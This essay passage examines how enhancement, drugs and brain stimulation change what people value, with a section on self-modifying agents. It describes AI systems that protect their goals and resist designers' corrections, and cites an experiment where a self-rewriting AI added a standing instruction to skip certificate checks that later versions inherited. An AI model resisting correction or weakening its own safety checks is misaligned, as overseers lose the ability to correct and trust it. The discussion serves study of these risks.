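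Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment*, reviewed 349 studies, most of them of Parkinson's patients. Estimates of how many patients have impulsive-compulsive behaviors range from about 6 per cent in some East Asian groups to more than half elsewhere, with most between 15 and 35 per cent. The median estimates were 7.9 per cent for hypersexuality, 7.2 for compulsive shopping and 3.9 for gambling. The reviewers did not grade the studies by quality, and some of the spread probably comes from differences in how studies defined the behaviors.

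Studies that follow patients over time give better evidence about cause. Corvol (2019), in *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, describes a cohort of 411 patients who had had the disease for five years or less at the start. Specialists interviewed them every year for up to five years. Among the 306 who began without an impulse control disorder, an estimated 46 per cent developed one within five years. The estimate was 51.5 per cent for those who had ever taken an agonist and 12.4 per cent for those who never had. Few patients had never taken one, so the second figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 30 per cent. Higher doses and longer treatment were each associated with more disorders. The treatments were not assigned at random, but the association with dose makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

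The disease may contribute, but similar problems occur in people without it. Doctors also give dopamine agonists to patients with pituitary adenomas, which are usually benign tumours. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (2026) reports that these patients had 2.4 times the odds of an impulse-control disorder compared with people who did not take the drugs. The association was clear for hypersexuality but not for gambling or shopping.

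One proposed explanation closely resembles Yudkowsky's mechanism. Early Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine unevenly in a brain structure called the striatum. The upper part, which helps control movement, loses more than the lower part, which deals with reward. A dose that is right for the upper part may be an overdose for the lower part, and this imbalance could make the patient want to gamble.

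It is less clear whether his *values* have changed. A man who loses his savings at a casino may still believe that his family matters more than roulette. On Scheffler's account of valuing, he has acquired a powerful desire without believing it is worth satisfying. The studies mostly count behaviours rather than record what patients think makes life worthwhile. So there is good evidence that altering brain chemistry can change what people want, but much weaker evidence about whether it changes what they value.

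### Whether the patients noticed and recovered

Patients often don't report these changes in their behaviour. In a Swiss study that Wolfschlag and colleagues describe, relatives reported hypersexuality in 55 per cent of patients, while only 17 per cent of the patients reported it themselves. In a Swedish study, 49 per cent had told their doctors about their behaviour. Most relatives had received no warning that the drugs could cause it and had to contact the clinic themselves.

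People may notice a change but not mention it, since shame can lead them to hide gambling or a sexual compulsion. Relatives don't always see more than patients do. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease* (2026) found no consistent difference between patients' and caregivers' answers to the same two questionnaires. On one of them, patients scored themselves slightly higher overall than their caregivers scored them. For a guardian, the woman's sister would therefore be a useful but fallible witness, and the woman herself might notice a change and not mention it.

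The disorders seem to be reversible in many cases. In Corvol's cohort, they gradually resolved after patients stopped taking the agonist. Lowering the dose may not be enough. Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017), in *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use with impulse control disorders*, found that even patients who had cut their dose by more than half had the disorders more often than people who had never used the drugs. The difference was no longer statistically significant only in those who stopped altogether.

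In two follow-up studies, impulse control disorders often persisted, but mostly while the cause, a dopamine agonist, was still present. The studies are therefore weak evidence that the desires would outlast the drug. In *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues followed 78 patients who had a disorder and 71 who did not, for an average of 4.4 years. At the end, 54 per cent of the first group still had one, and 21 per cent of the second had developed one. But doctors considered stopping the agonist for only 19 per cent of the affected patients, and more than halving the dose for 13 per cent. In *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease and RBD*, researchers interviewed 28 patients again after a year or more. Half had improved, 21 per cent were stable and 29 per cent had got worse, but only one of the 23 taking an agonist had given it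 up completely.

Stopping an agonist has risks too. In the study by Wirth and colleagues, 22 per cent of the affected patients had more difficulty starting movements after their treatment changed, compared with 9 per cent of the others. Withdrawal can also cause anxiety, depression and craving for the drug. A patient who knows what the drug has done to him may still want to keep taking it because it lets him walk. The woman could face a similar choice if she could recover an old attachment only by giving up the mind she now thinks with.

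### Electrodes and the dispute over personality

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send regular pulses into a chosen region of the brain. In Parkinson's disease, the aim is to improve movement. Early case reports described patients who moved better and felt they had become someone else, and ethicists have argued about the procedure ever since. The argument is hard to settle partly because scholars have no agreed definition of personality, as *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) notes.

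Standard questionnaires have not settled whether deep brain stimulation changes the personality of people with Parkinson's disease. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2023) tabulate the findings by trait in *Corrigendum: Does personality change follow deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease patients?* Of four studies that measured novelty-seeking, two found no change, one found a decrease or no change, and one found an increase or no change.

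Two recent studies asked patients and relatives directly and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 17 patients with electrodes and 15 who received a dopamine-related drug through a pump. Patients and relatives looked back and marked each of 44 characteristics as increased, decreased or unchanged. Of the 17 patients with electrodes, 12 thought they had become less outgoing. Fourteen of their relatives thought the patients had become more emotionally unstable. Patients and relatives disagreed most about kindness and trust (agreeableness). Eight patients thought theirs had increased, while seven relatives thought it had decreased (the paper's abstract gives four relatives).

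One would fear this pattern from enhancement, where the changed person feels kinder but her family disagrees. But the method exaggerates change, because it counted a trait as higher or lower if the answers leaned even slightly one way. The typical patient had also had the electrodes for four years, while the disease advanced, and everyone relied on memory.

Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, avoided relying on memory by starting before the operation. They asked each patient to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Patients and their care partners then rated how strongly the patient showed those characteristics before surgery and again six and twelve months after it. Forty-nine pairs completed the study. On average, the ratings rose. At six months, the team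 found 43 changes of at least one standard deviation, which it counted as meaningful, in 27 patients. Of these changes, 38 were increases, and the five decreases occurred in four patients. Care partners' ratings gave almost the same numbers.

A guardian could copy this design by asking the woman at thirty what she most wants to keep and later checking whether she has kept it. But the guardian would need to fill some gaps. Patients could lose something they had not thought to name, and a year may be too short. A patient's idea of compassion may also have changed by the time she rates her own after surgery, so the care partner's agreement matters. Neither team compared its patients with similar untreated people, so neither can separate the effects of the treatment from those of the disease or ordinary ageing.

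Some changes may also be recoveries. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, a review of interview studies, describes a 2020 study by Thomson of 11 patients and their caregivers, before surgery and nine months after. Some felt the operation had brought back the person they knew before the illness. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, changing how someone thinks and behaves can be the purpose of the treatment. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* describes patients who gain clarity as their intrusive thoughts weaken and can act more in line with their own desires. A guardian can't explain changes in a healthy woman of thirty this way, because she has no lost self to recover.

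### Antidepressants and psilocybin

Drugs for depression can change personality as well as mood. In a trial that Tony Tang and colleagues published in 2009, 240 adults with major depression received the antidepressant paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. Patients on paroxetine reported nearly seven times as large a fall in neuroticism as placebo patients whose depression had improved just as much. This suggests that the drug did something beyond lifting their depression, and most people would presumably welcome the result. A reader of Yudkowsky's reported that another antidepressant, escitalopram, brought more energy and a better mood but also a less welcome taste for pointless arguments, which the reader thought a less introspective person would have missed. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how a small change in what someone wants can accompany a benefit.

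Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, is closer to enhancement because researchers have given it to healthy people. Katherine MacLean and colleagues reported in 2011 that volunteers who had a mystical experience during a high-dose session scored higher on openness, a trait that covers imagination and interest in new ideas and experiences. Their scores were still higher more than a year later. Volunteers who didn't have a mystical experience showed no such rise. If the effect is real, a single session can produce a lasting change that doesn't depend on continuing to take the drug.

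### How much people change anyway

A guardian needs to know how much of this would have happened without treatment. In *Evolution of impulsive–compulsive behaviors and cognition in Parkinson’s disease*, 47 per cent of 124 patients reported impulsive behaviours at some point over four years, but so did 18 per cent of 156 people without the disease. Seven per cent of the people who had no such behaviours at the start developed them during the study. The four longitudinal studies of values found that values change too.

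People seem to expect what they want to change little. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported asking more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past decade or would change in the next. At every age, people thought they had changed a good deal but would change relatively little from now on, which the psychologists called the end of history illusion. Thirty-year-olds predicted less change over the coming decade than forty-year-olds remembered over the past one.

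This comparison relies partly on memory. If forty-year-olds exaggerate how different they used to be, the thirty-year-olds' predictions could be accurate. The people who looked back also grew up in different years from those who looked forward. To test the illusion properly, researchers would have to record people's predictions and measure the same people again ten years later.

Even a weaker version of the illusion would probably lead the woman, at thirty, to underestimate how much she would change without enhancement. If she changed a lot after enhancement, she or her sister might then blame the enhancement for all of it. The guardian could correct for this by comparing her with people her age who had declined enhancement.

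### Slow change against fast

Almost none of this research compares slow with fast change. The closest comparison is between ordinary tablets of a dopamine agonist and extended-release ones, which deliver the drug more evenly. Wolfschlag and colleagues found that some studies reported a lower risk of impulsive behaviour with extended-release tablets, while others reported the same risk for both. But these tablets smooth the dose over a day, whereas the woman's two schedules differ by two centuries.

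The delay before the disorders appear is more informative. In one four-year study, 39 per cent of patients who took an agonist and had no disorder at the start developed one, typically about 23 months after beginning the drug. With a skin patch that releases the drug over 24 hours, the median delay was four to five years. A doctor who checked patients for a year and then declared the treatment safe would have missed most of these cases. If enhancement had side effects with a similar delay, a woman who doubled her capacity every day would complete all 6.64 doublings before the side effects of the first appeared. Pausing for several years between doublings would reveal many of these effects, and pausing for thirty might not reveal many more.

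It is unclear how far these findings apply to enhancement. The patients were ill, many were in their sixties, and most took drugs that act directly on the brain's reward system. Improving working memory might not affect that system. But these treatments are tiny changes compared with a hundredfold increase in mental capacity, and their effects on desire surprised the doctors who prescribed them. A guardian could get better evidence by assigning healthy volunteers to different speeds of moderate enhancement, recording beforehand what each most wanted to keep, and following them for at least a decade.

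## How small approved steps can add up to a change nobody would approve

Volunteers in such a trial could approve every step and still end up with values they would have refused at the start. This can happen even when they understand each change perfectly, as a story about Gandhi illustrates.

### Gandhi and the pill

In one thought experiment, somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses it, even for $1 million, because he doesn't want people to die and knows that they would. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) considers a pill that comes with the same money but makes Gandhi only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. Gandhi takes this one, because he would still be a pacifist and could save lives by giving the money to charity.

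Suppose Gandhi would accept losing 5 per cent of his reluctance to kill, because at 95 per cent he is still sure that he would live as a pacifist. After five pills the offer is still open, but he now cares a little less about pacifism, so losing another 5 per cent seems as tolerable to him as losing the first 5 per cent did to the original Gandhi. The same thing happens again at 90 per cent. After twenty such rounds, he has $100 million and no reluctance to kill.

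Nobody deceives Gandhi, and he knows what each pill does. The process goes wrong because each pill changes the values he uses to judge the next one. The woman could lose her fondness for her sister in the same way, gaining mental capacity where Gandhi gains money. She could end up with a bargain she would have refused if offered all at once.

The story assumes that each successive version of Gandhi tolerates the same further loss of pacifism. If each version accepted only half as much as the one before (5 per cent, then 2.5, then 1.25), the total loss would never exceed 10 per cent, and he would remain a pacifist. But a man who cares less about pacifism seems likely to tolerate losing more of it, so the losses would grow with each step.

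A first step can also make later steps more likely without changing anyone's values. The legal scholar Volokh (2003) discusses "cost-lowering" slopes in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*. For example, once the woman has an implant, the next upgrade may not need surgery. Alexander mentions another kind, in which people give up something they would have needed to resist the next step. An enhancement that made the woman more trusting might do this.

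### A limit fixed in advance

Gandhi could avoid the problem by taking no pills, but Alexander thinks it would be odd to turn down $1 million when he would still behave almost exactly as before. He suggests that Gandhi, before he takes any, set a limit of five pills and bind his later selves to it. Gandhi could swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this a Schelling fence. He uses "Schelling point" to mean an arbitrary point that people come to treat as a special dividing line.

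The limit needs enforcing because once Gandhi is at 95 per cent, he will want to move it to 90 and bind his later selves there instead. An oath works only if the pills don't weaken his respect for oaths, and the friend's threat works only if he still cares about his possessions. The woman would also need a safeguard that enhancement doesn't weaken, so a guardian's refusal would be more dependable than a promise to herself.

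In Alexander's other example, a man playing a computer game plans to stop at midnight. At midnight he values the next ten minutes very highly and the minutes after that much less, so he allows himself ten more, and at 12:10 he reasons the same way. The passing of time, rather than a pill, changes what he prefers. He does better if he commits to a stopping time early in the evening and chooses midnight, because a round number is easier to defend than 12:10.

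By the same reasoning, the woman should choose her limit before the first doubling, and "one doubling" would be easier to defend later than "1.3 doublings". But she would be choosing it when she knew least about what enhancement is like.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Computer scientists have studied a mathematical version of Gandhi's problem, because a program that can rewrite its own code may also be able to rewrite its goals. They use "agent" to mean anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal.

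In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their goals from modification. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explains why with the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If it lost that goal, it would play less chess, which is a bad outcome by its present goal. A modification that makes it more efficient helps it for the rest of its existence, but one that subtly alters its goals does harm for just as long. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before they change anything. He also imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them, after which it works against everything it used to want.

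He allows three exceptions: an agent's goal might be about its own goals, its goals might take up expensive memory, or it might deter attackers by acquiring a real desire for revenge. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one might give up some of its goals to save the rest.

The system that accepts payment is in much the same position as Gandhi. By his own standards, a donation of $1 million may well save more lives than losing 1 per cent of his reluctance to kill would endanger. Someone can therefore protect their goals and still take the first pill, and even the fifth.

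Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has, because by the time it fails to achieve the old goal, it no longer has that goal. A critic on the forum LessWrong replies with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose her wish to paint it unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic thinks Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is choosing something that will prevent it.

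The critic's reply is convincing for some desires. If the woman wants her sister to be well looked after in a century, she wants this whether or not she herself will still care by then, so she has a reason now to make sure she still cares. Someone who likes cake has no such reason to make sure she keeps liking it. If Southan and colleagues are right even about desires like the one for the sister's care, a guardian can't count on the woman's rationality to protect her values, however clever she becomes.

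### When a perfectly rational agent can safely change itself

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when the option of self-modification is harmless. In their model, time passes in steps. At each step the agent acts on the world and also chooses its policy for the next step, which is the rule that will select its next action. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, which measures how far it satisfies the agent's goals. Later steps count for less, by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so the total value of a future is

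u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

which can't exceed 1/(1 − γ).

They compare three agents that differ in which goals each uses to judge the future and in who each assumes will make the choices in it.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Assumes future choices come from | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Its present policy | Adopts a goal that anything would satisfy |
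| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy | Is indifferent to modifying itself, so may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goals | The policy it will have then | Makes only harmless modifications |

A hedonistic Gandhi would welcome a pill that left him content with whatever happened, including murder. An ignorant Gandhi would take the first pill intending to stop at five, because he assumes he will still think the same way when he decides about the sixth. A realistic Gandhi would foresee that after five he will want more, so he would refuse the first pill unless he could enforce the limit.

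The main theorem concerns the realistic agent. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far, π₁ the original policy, and πₜ the policy that the agent follows at time *t*. Let Q₁(*h*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* after *h*, as judged by the original goals. If π₁ is optimal, then at every time *t*

Q₁(*h*, πₜ(*h*)) = Q₁(*h*, π₁(*h*)).

However often the agent has modified itself, it acts exactly as well by its original goals as its original self would have in the same situation. The proof goes one step at a time. An optimal agent would never choose a worse successor, because that choice would not be optimal. Each successor is therefore also optimal and faces the same choice. Small approved steps are safe here because no step loses anything, so the total loss is zero however many steps there are.

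Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives an earlier proof for agents that modify themselves only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues extend the result to agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options, so a perfectly rational agent doesn't need a bias against change to be safe.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions, however. The agent must always find the best action and know what every modification will do to it. Its goals and beliefs must also depend only on what happens in the world, not on the modifications themselves.

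### What a small imperfection can do

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the assumption of perfection. They consider four kinds of agent, each with a small error of size ε (epsilon):

- An imperfect optimiser makes choices whose total expected value is within ε of the best available.
- A misaligned agent has slightly wrong goals.
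- An ignorant agent has slightly wrong beliefs about the world.
- An impatient agent discounts the future too heavily.

Wrong goals, wrong beliefs and impatience can all cause losses, but the losses don't grow with time. An agent with one of these faults still optimises perfectly by its own mistaken standards, so it never chooses a successor that looks worse by those standards, and the original mistake doesn't grow. For the misaligned agent, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however much time passes.

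Imperfect optimisation is different. At time *t*, the loss can be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

Because of discounting, a loss of size δ at time *t* counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. The agent's choices may fall short by up to ε as judged at the start, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. That bound grows exponentially with *t* until it reaches the most the agent can lose.

Suppose, for illustration, that each step is a year, γ is 0.95 and ε is 0.01. The greatest possible value is then 20, so the agent starts within 0.05 per cent of the maximum. It could be losing 0.65 per cent of the maximum after 50 years, 8.4 per cent after 100 years and all of it after about 149 years, well within the two centuries of the slow schedule. With the same ε but γ at 0.99, total loss would take more than 900 years, because the agent cares more about the distant future.

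A constant loss can still be large. If an agent's probability estimates are off by up to one percentage point at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.95, the bound on its loss is about 32 per cent of the maximum from the start. The worst-case loss is at least half that bound.

These are all worst cases. Tětek and colleagues claim only that nobody can guarantee imperfect optimisers won't deteriorate this badly, not that they usually do. They expect the analysis would look quite different if errors varied at random instead of merely staying below a limit.

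### How far the theory fits people

People are imperfect optimisers with partly mistaken beliefs, and we can't safely assume that they are among the agents whose errors don't grow. But several of the model's other assumptions are too pessimistic for the woman's case. The agents can make any modification at any time and have no outside help in correcting their goals, while she has a guardian who can help her and can have only the modifications it offers. The agents also don't mind modification as such. Many people do, which may protect them from some harmful changes and make them refuse some good ones.

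In other ways the theory idealizes people. An agent in these models has a precise utility function, and the woman could hardly write hers down. Everitt and colleagues' guarantee also requires her to foresee what each change will do. The doctors who first saw dopamine drugs turn patients into gamblers could not foresee that. The agents' preferences also stay consistent over time, whereas people discount the future inconsistently, as the man with the computer game did.

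Discounting also raises a difficulty for Parfit's suggestion that people may reasonably care less about future selves they are less connected to. In the model, discounting the future allows an imperfect optimiser to deteriorate quickly. If the woman discounts her 230-year-old self, she may accept changes now that are very bad for that self.

Other research suggests that self-modification can damage an agent's ability to learn from its mistakes. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers an agent that modifies itself only when it can prove the change brings an immediate gain. Widening the range of hypotheses it can consider might bring such a gain by letting it fit its evidence better. But if the range grows without limit, the agent can fit almost any evidence, and a finite amount of evidence no longer shows which hypothesis is right. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic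 Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to safety and warns that such an agent may stop responding properly to correction.

Similarly, as the woman becomes cleverer, she might find it easier to explain away her sister's complaint that she has grown cold. This is only an analogy, since the results are about formal learners, but it gives a reason to worry even about enhancements that clearly improve her reasoning.

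### How many steps are best

If one leap is dangerous and many small steps can be too, the best number of steps may be somewhere in between. The following model is only an illustration and uses invented numbers.

Suppose the woman's enhancement is a total change *D*, which the guardian divides into *N* equal steps. The guardian has to predict how each step will affect her values. If it predicts by extending a smooth curve in a straight line, its error grows roughly with the square of the step's size, so each step adds an error of *c*(*D*/*N*)², where *c* measures how poor the predictions are. All *N* steps together add *cD*²/*N*, so smaller steps reduce the total error.

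Each step also adds a fixed error *e* that nobody detects. An operation may have side effects too slight to notice, for example, or each review may shift her standards a little. Over *N* steps this adds *eN*, which grows with the number of steps. The total error is

E(*N*) = *cD*²/*N* + *eN*.

Setting the derivative, −*cD*²/*N*² + *e*, to zero gives the best number of steps, *N* = *D*√(*c*/*e*). The two kinds of error are then equal, and the total is 2*D*√(*ce*). With *D* = 10, *c* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.01, the results are:

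| Number of steps | Prediction error | Undetected error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 10.01 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 10.01 |

Making the change in one leap or in a thousand steps produces about sixteen times as much error as making it in 32 steps. The guardian doesn't have to find the exact best number, since anything from 10 to 100 steps keeps the error below twice the minimum.

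The best number of steps depends on how well the guardian can predict changes and find hidden errors. If its predictions were a thousand times more accurate, making *c* 0.0001, the best plan would be a single leap, with a total error of only 0.02. The case for small steps therefore depends on the guardian's ignorance, as it did with Yudkowsky's AI that calculates every adjustment to the brain in advance. If the guardian were instead a hundred times better at finding hidden errors, the best number of steps would rise to about 316, with a total error of 0.06.

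The formula does not include time. Going slowly therefore helps only if the pauses let the guardian find enough hidden errors, or improve its next prediction enough, to outweigh the ordinary drift in her values.

The model is least plausible for very small steps. In the thousand-step plan, each step changes the woman by 0.01 and adds an undetected error of 0.01, so the side effect is as large as the enhancement. If the hidden error could never exceed a tenth of the step, a thousand steps would give a total of about 1 instead of 10, which is somewhat worse than 32 steps and much better than one leap. So the argument against very small steps depends on whether each step does some harm that doesn't shrink with the size of the step. But if Yudkowsky is right that every alteration uses up some of the brain's tolerance, the harm would rise with each step, and the guardian should take fewer.

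### Random errors and a constant bias

The model also assumes that the hidden errors all point the same way. If they point in random directions, many cancel, and their typical total grows with √*N* instead of *N*. A thousand random errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.3, while a thousand in the same direction add up to 10. With random errors, the best plan in the example has about 160 steps and a total error of roughly 0.2.

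Gandhi's losses add up because he is always paid for changing in the same direction. Enhancement could also keep shifting values in one direction. If each step makes the woman value intellectual pleasures slightly more and company slightly less, she has no reason to expect a later step to reverse this.

Errors can also persist because later stages inherit them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an AI system that rewrites itself and its method of improvement. The experimenters gave it practice tasks involving websites whose security certificates no outside authority had confirmed. The system then added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on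 clean tasks. The experiment shows that more steps don't necessarily remove an early mistake, although a brain isn't a program with a list of instructions.

A steady drift can be far smaller than the random changes around it and still eventually dominate. Suppose the woman's values vary at random by 0.01 a day and also drift by 0.0001 a day in one direction. Over 200 years, or about 73,000 days, the random changes typically add up to 2.7 and the drift to 7.3. Each day's drift is a hundredth of the random change, so nobody comparing her with how she was the day before would notice it. The drift overtakes the random changes after about 10,000 days, or 27 years, and only a comparison over a similar period is likely to reveal it.

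### Comparing with the last step or with the start

Step comparison checks a changed person against the previous stage, and starting-point comparison checks her against the person who began the process. They give different results even when the guardian does the checking and can measure her values accurately.

| What happens | Step comparison | Starting-point comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One large step goes badly wrong | Catches it | Catches it |
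| Many small losses in the same direction | Misses them | Catches them |
| Many small changes that cancel out | Allows them | Allows them |
| A slaveholder slowly comes to reject slavery | Allows it | Blocks it |

If the guardian stops the thousand-step process only when a single step causes an error of more than 0.02, it never intervenes, and the total error reaches 10. If it instead stops the process when the total error since the start exceeds 1, it intervenes after about 100 steps. The 32-step plan would still finish under this second rule. Gandhi's limit of five pills is also measured from the starting point, which is why the Gandhi at 95 per cent wants to replace it with a limit that starts from himself.

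The slaveholder example shows a drawback of this protection. A guardian can measure how far someone's values have moved without knowing whether the movement was a loss or a discovery. Suppose that in each of the thousand steps the woman's values move by 0.01 through hidden errors and by another 0.02 because she has learned something. Her distance from the start reaches 1 after about 33 steps, which triggers the rule, and the guardian stops her with only 3 per cent of the enhancement complete, even though two-thirds of the change came from learning.

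The formal theory has the same problem. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent can modify itself safely because it protects its original goals. They point out that it does this even if the goals are wrong, so it resists designers who try to correct them. If its designers meant its goals to develop as it learned, the agent would have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

It is also unclear why the guardian should measure change from the woman's values at thirty. Her values had been changing since she was born, and at fifteen she might have objected to some of the ones she has now. A guardian that had started comparing at fifteen would have protected a different set. The best reason for choosing thirty is that enhancement begins then, so the comparison covers the process whose risks the guardian is trying to control. This doesn't imply that her values at thirty were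 the right ones.

A guardian could reduce this drawback by comparing over several periods at once, such as a day, ten years and the whole process. The ten-year comparison would catch many drifts too slow to notice from day to day, though not the slowest ones, and would leave her room to change a great deal over two centuries. The guardian could treat a large change over the whole process as a reason to pause and investigate instead of as an automatic veto. If the woman had stopped visiting her sister, it could look for the step at which her visits began to decline and check whether she had learned something about her sister then or had only had another upgrade.

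## How fast a mind should grow for its life to stay worth living

A guardian that cared only about preventing drift would have little reason to offer enhancement. Some writers on the far future think that withholding it would also harm people, because a very long life goes stale unless the mind living it keeps growing. Some of them also think that something valuable would be lost if a mind grew too fast. If both claims are right, there may be a best speed for the woman to grow, even if enhancement has no side effects and doesn't change her values.

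### What fun theory is for

Fun theory is Yudkowsky's name for his inquiry into what would keep very long and powerful lives worth living. He first wrote about it in 2002 and returned to it in a series of essays in December 2008 and January 2009. *Fun Theory*, LessWrong's reference page on the subject, explains why anyone would want one. Critics of life extension and enhancement often object that the result would be boring, and utopian writers have done little to answer them. George Orwell complained that the Christian heaven, as usually portrayed, would attract nobody. If nobody can imagine a future worth living in, fewer people will work towards one.

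In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky criticizes writers who try to make their perfect societies comforting and safe. He expects a really good future to make us uncomfortable because it is better than what we know. He thinks people need challenge, novelty and steady improvement, and that comfort can't replace these.

He also separates goals that are good to achieve from goals that are good to pursue. Suppose a researcher has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, and an alien offers her one for thirty dollars. She should take it, because the patients matter far more than her enjoyment of the work. But once people achieve a goal like this, they are finished with it, so it can't occupy them for thousands of years. To stay occupied that long, they need activities that take real effort and that they might fail at.

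Since the guardian already cures diseases, the woman probably wants to grow for her own sake, and then it matters how she gets there.

### Why a long life might need a growing mind

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Complex Novelty* begins with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* whose mind runs on a computer. Peer has written more than 300 comic operas, proved new results in mathematics and studied the brain for 67 years. Software that changes his interests at random has now made him love carving table legs, and he has carved 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying, partly because Peer learns nothing from the latest leg that he didn't learn from the others.

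Peer is missing the kind of learning that a Rubik's Cube offers. Someone who has never seen one can learn several deep ideas from it, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A second cube is less fun than the first, and so is a larger one, because an insight makes every similar problem easier. Learning therefore uses up the fun in any given kind of problem, and a cleverer person uses it up sooner because she learns faster.

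The problems worth doing lie between the trivial and the impossible. Making people less intelligent would not give them more of these problems, because a chimpanzee can't understand a Rubik's Cube at all. As a mind grows, some problems become too easy, but others that were impossible become merely very hard. Yudkowsky calls the whole range of worthwhile problems for a given mind its Fun Space, and he thinks the human one is larger than the chimpanzee's by more than the difference in brain size. He therefore argues in *My Childhood Death Spiral* that intelligence ought to rise throughout life instead of declining as it does now.

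The growth rate of Fun Space is a guess. In *Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) suggested that it grows exponentially when intelligence rises by equal steps, but admitted that he lacked the mathematics to show it. His evidence was the step from apes to humans, and a single step is also consistent with several slower kinds of growth. In 2008 he argued that even if Fun Space grew only with the square of a mind's size, there would be more of it than anyone could handle.

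He also looked for signs that deep insights never run out. The best he found comes from Turing machines, which are very simple abstract computers. The busy beaver number for *n* is the largest number of steps that a machine with *n* internal states can run before it stops. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth, which mathematicians proved only in 2024, is 47,176,870. No single program can calculate them all, which suggests that larger machines keep behaving in new ways. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but inconclusive, and concedes that few people would want to spend eternity on slightly larger Turing machines.

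There is a tension in the argument, because if a mind of fixed size has more to explore than it could ever get through, it doesn't need to grow to escape boredom. A better reason for growth in *Complex Novelty* is memory. Yudkowsky doubts that one human brain could hold every distinct lesson from human history without being overwhelmed by unrelated associations. On this version, the woman needs a larger mind to make sense of what she has already done. That would set a minimum speed for her growth, but a rather low one, since most people of eighty aren't obviously short of room for memories.

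### Williams and Vinge on living for ever

In his 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case*, the philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that an endless life would be a misfortune. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek in which an elixir has kept Elina Makropulos at the age of 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thinks she became this way because everything that could happen to a woman of her particular character and mean something to her had already happened, not because of bad luck or a gloomy temperament.

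Williams thought that people have reason to go on living because they have what he called categorical desires, which don't depend on assuming that one will be alive. The desire to finish a book can be categorical, while the desire to be free of pain for as long as one lives is not. He set two conditions for an endless life to be worth wanting. The person who lives it must clearly remain the same person, and her later life must be suitably related to the aims that make her want to survive now. If her character stays fixed, she will eventually be bored. If it changes enough to prevent boredom, her later life may have nothing to do with those aims.

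Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, described a similar dilemma in terms of mental capacity in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought that a mind must grow to live indefinitely, because one whose capacity never increased would resemble a tape loop more than a person after a few thousand years. But he asks what fellow feeling a mind that has grown great enough can have for the soul it once was. Vinge allows that the later being would be everything the original was and vastly more. That may not comfort the woman, since she could remember every afternoon with her sister and no longer care about any of them.

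The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in 1994 that only some pleasures wear out. A person may want to climb a certain mountain only once, but can enjoy music, good food or the company of friends indefinitely by spacing them out. If enough pleasures can be repeated like this, the woman could live for a very long time without growing, and she would not face Vinge's dilemma.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) suggests another solution. He thinks people shouldn't be bored by very basic processes, such as breathing, or by very general ones, such as learning from evidence and caring about other minds. They should look for novelty at the levels in between. A person could then keep the same character forever while continuing to do new things with it.

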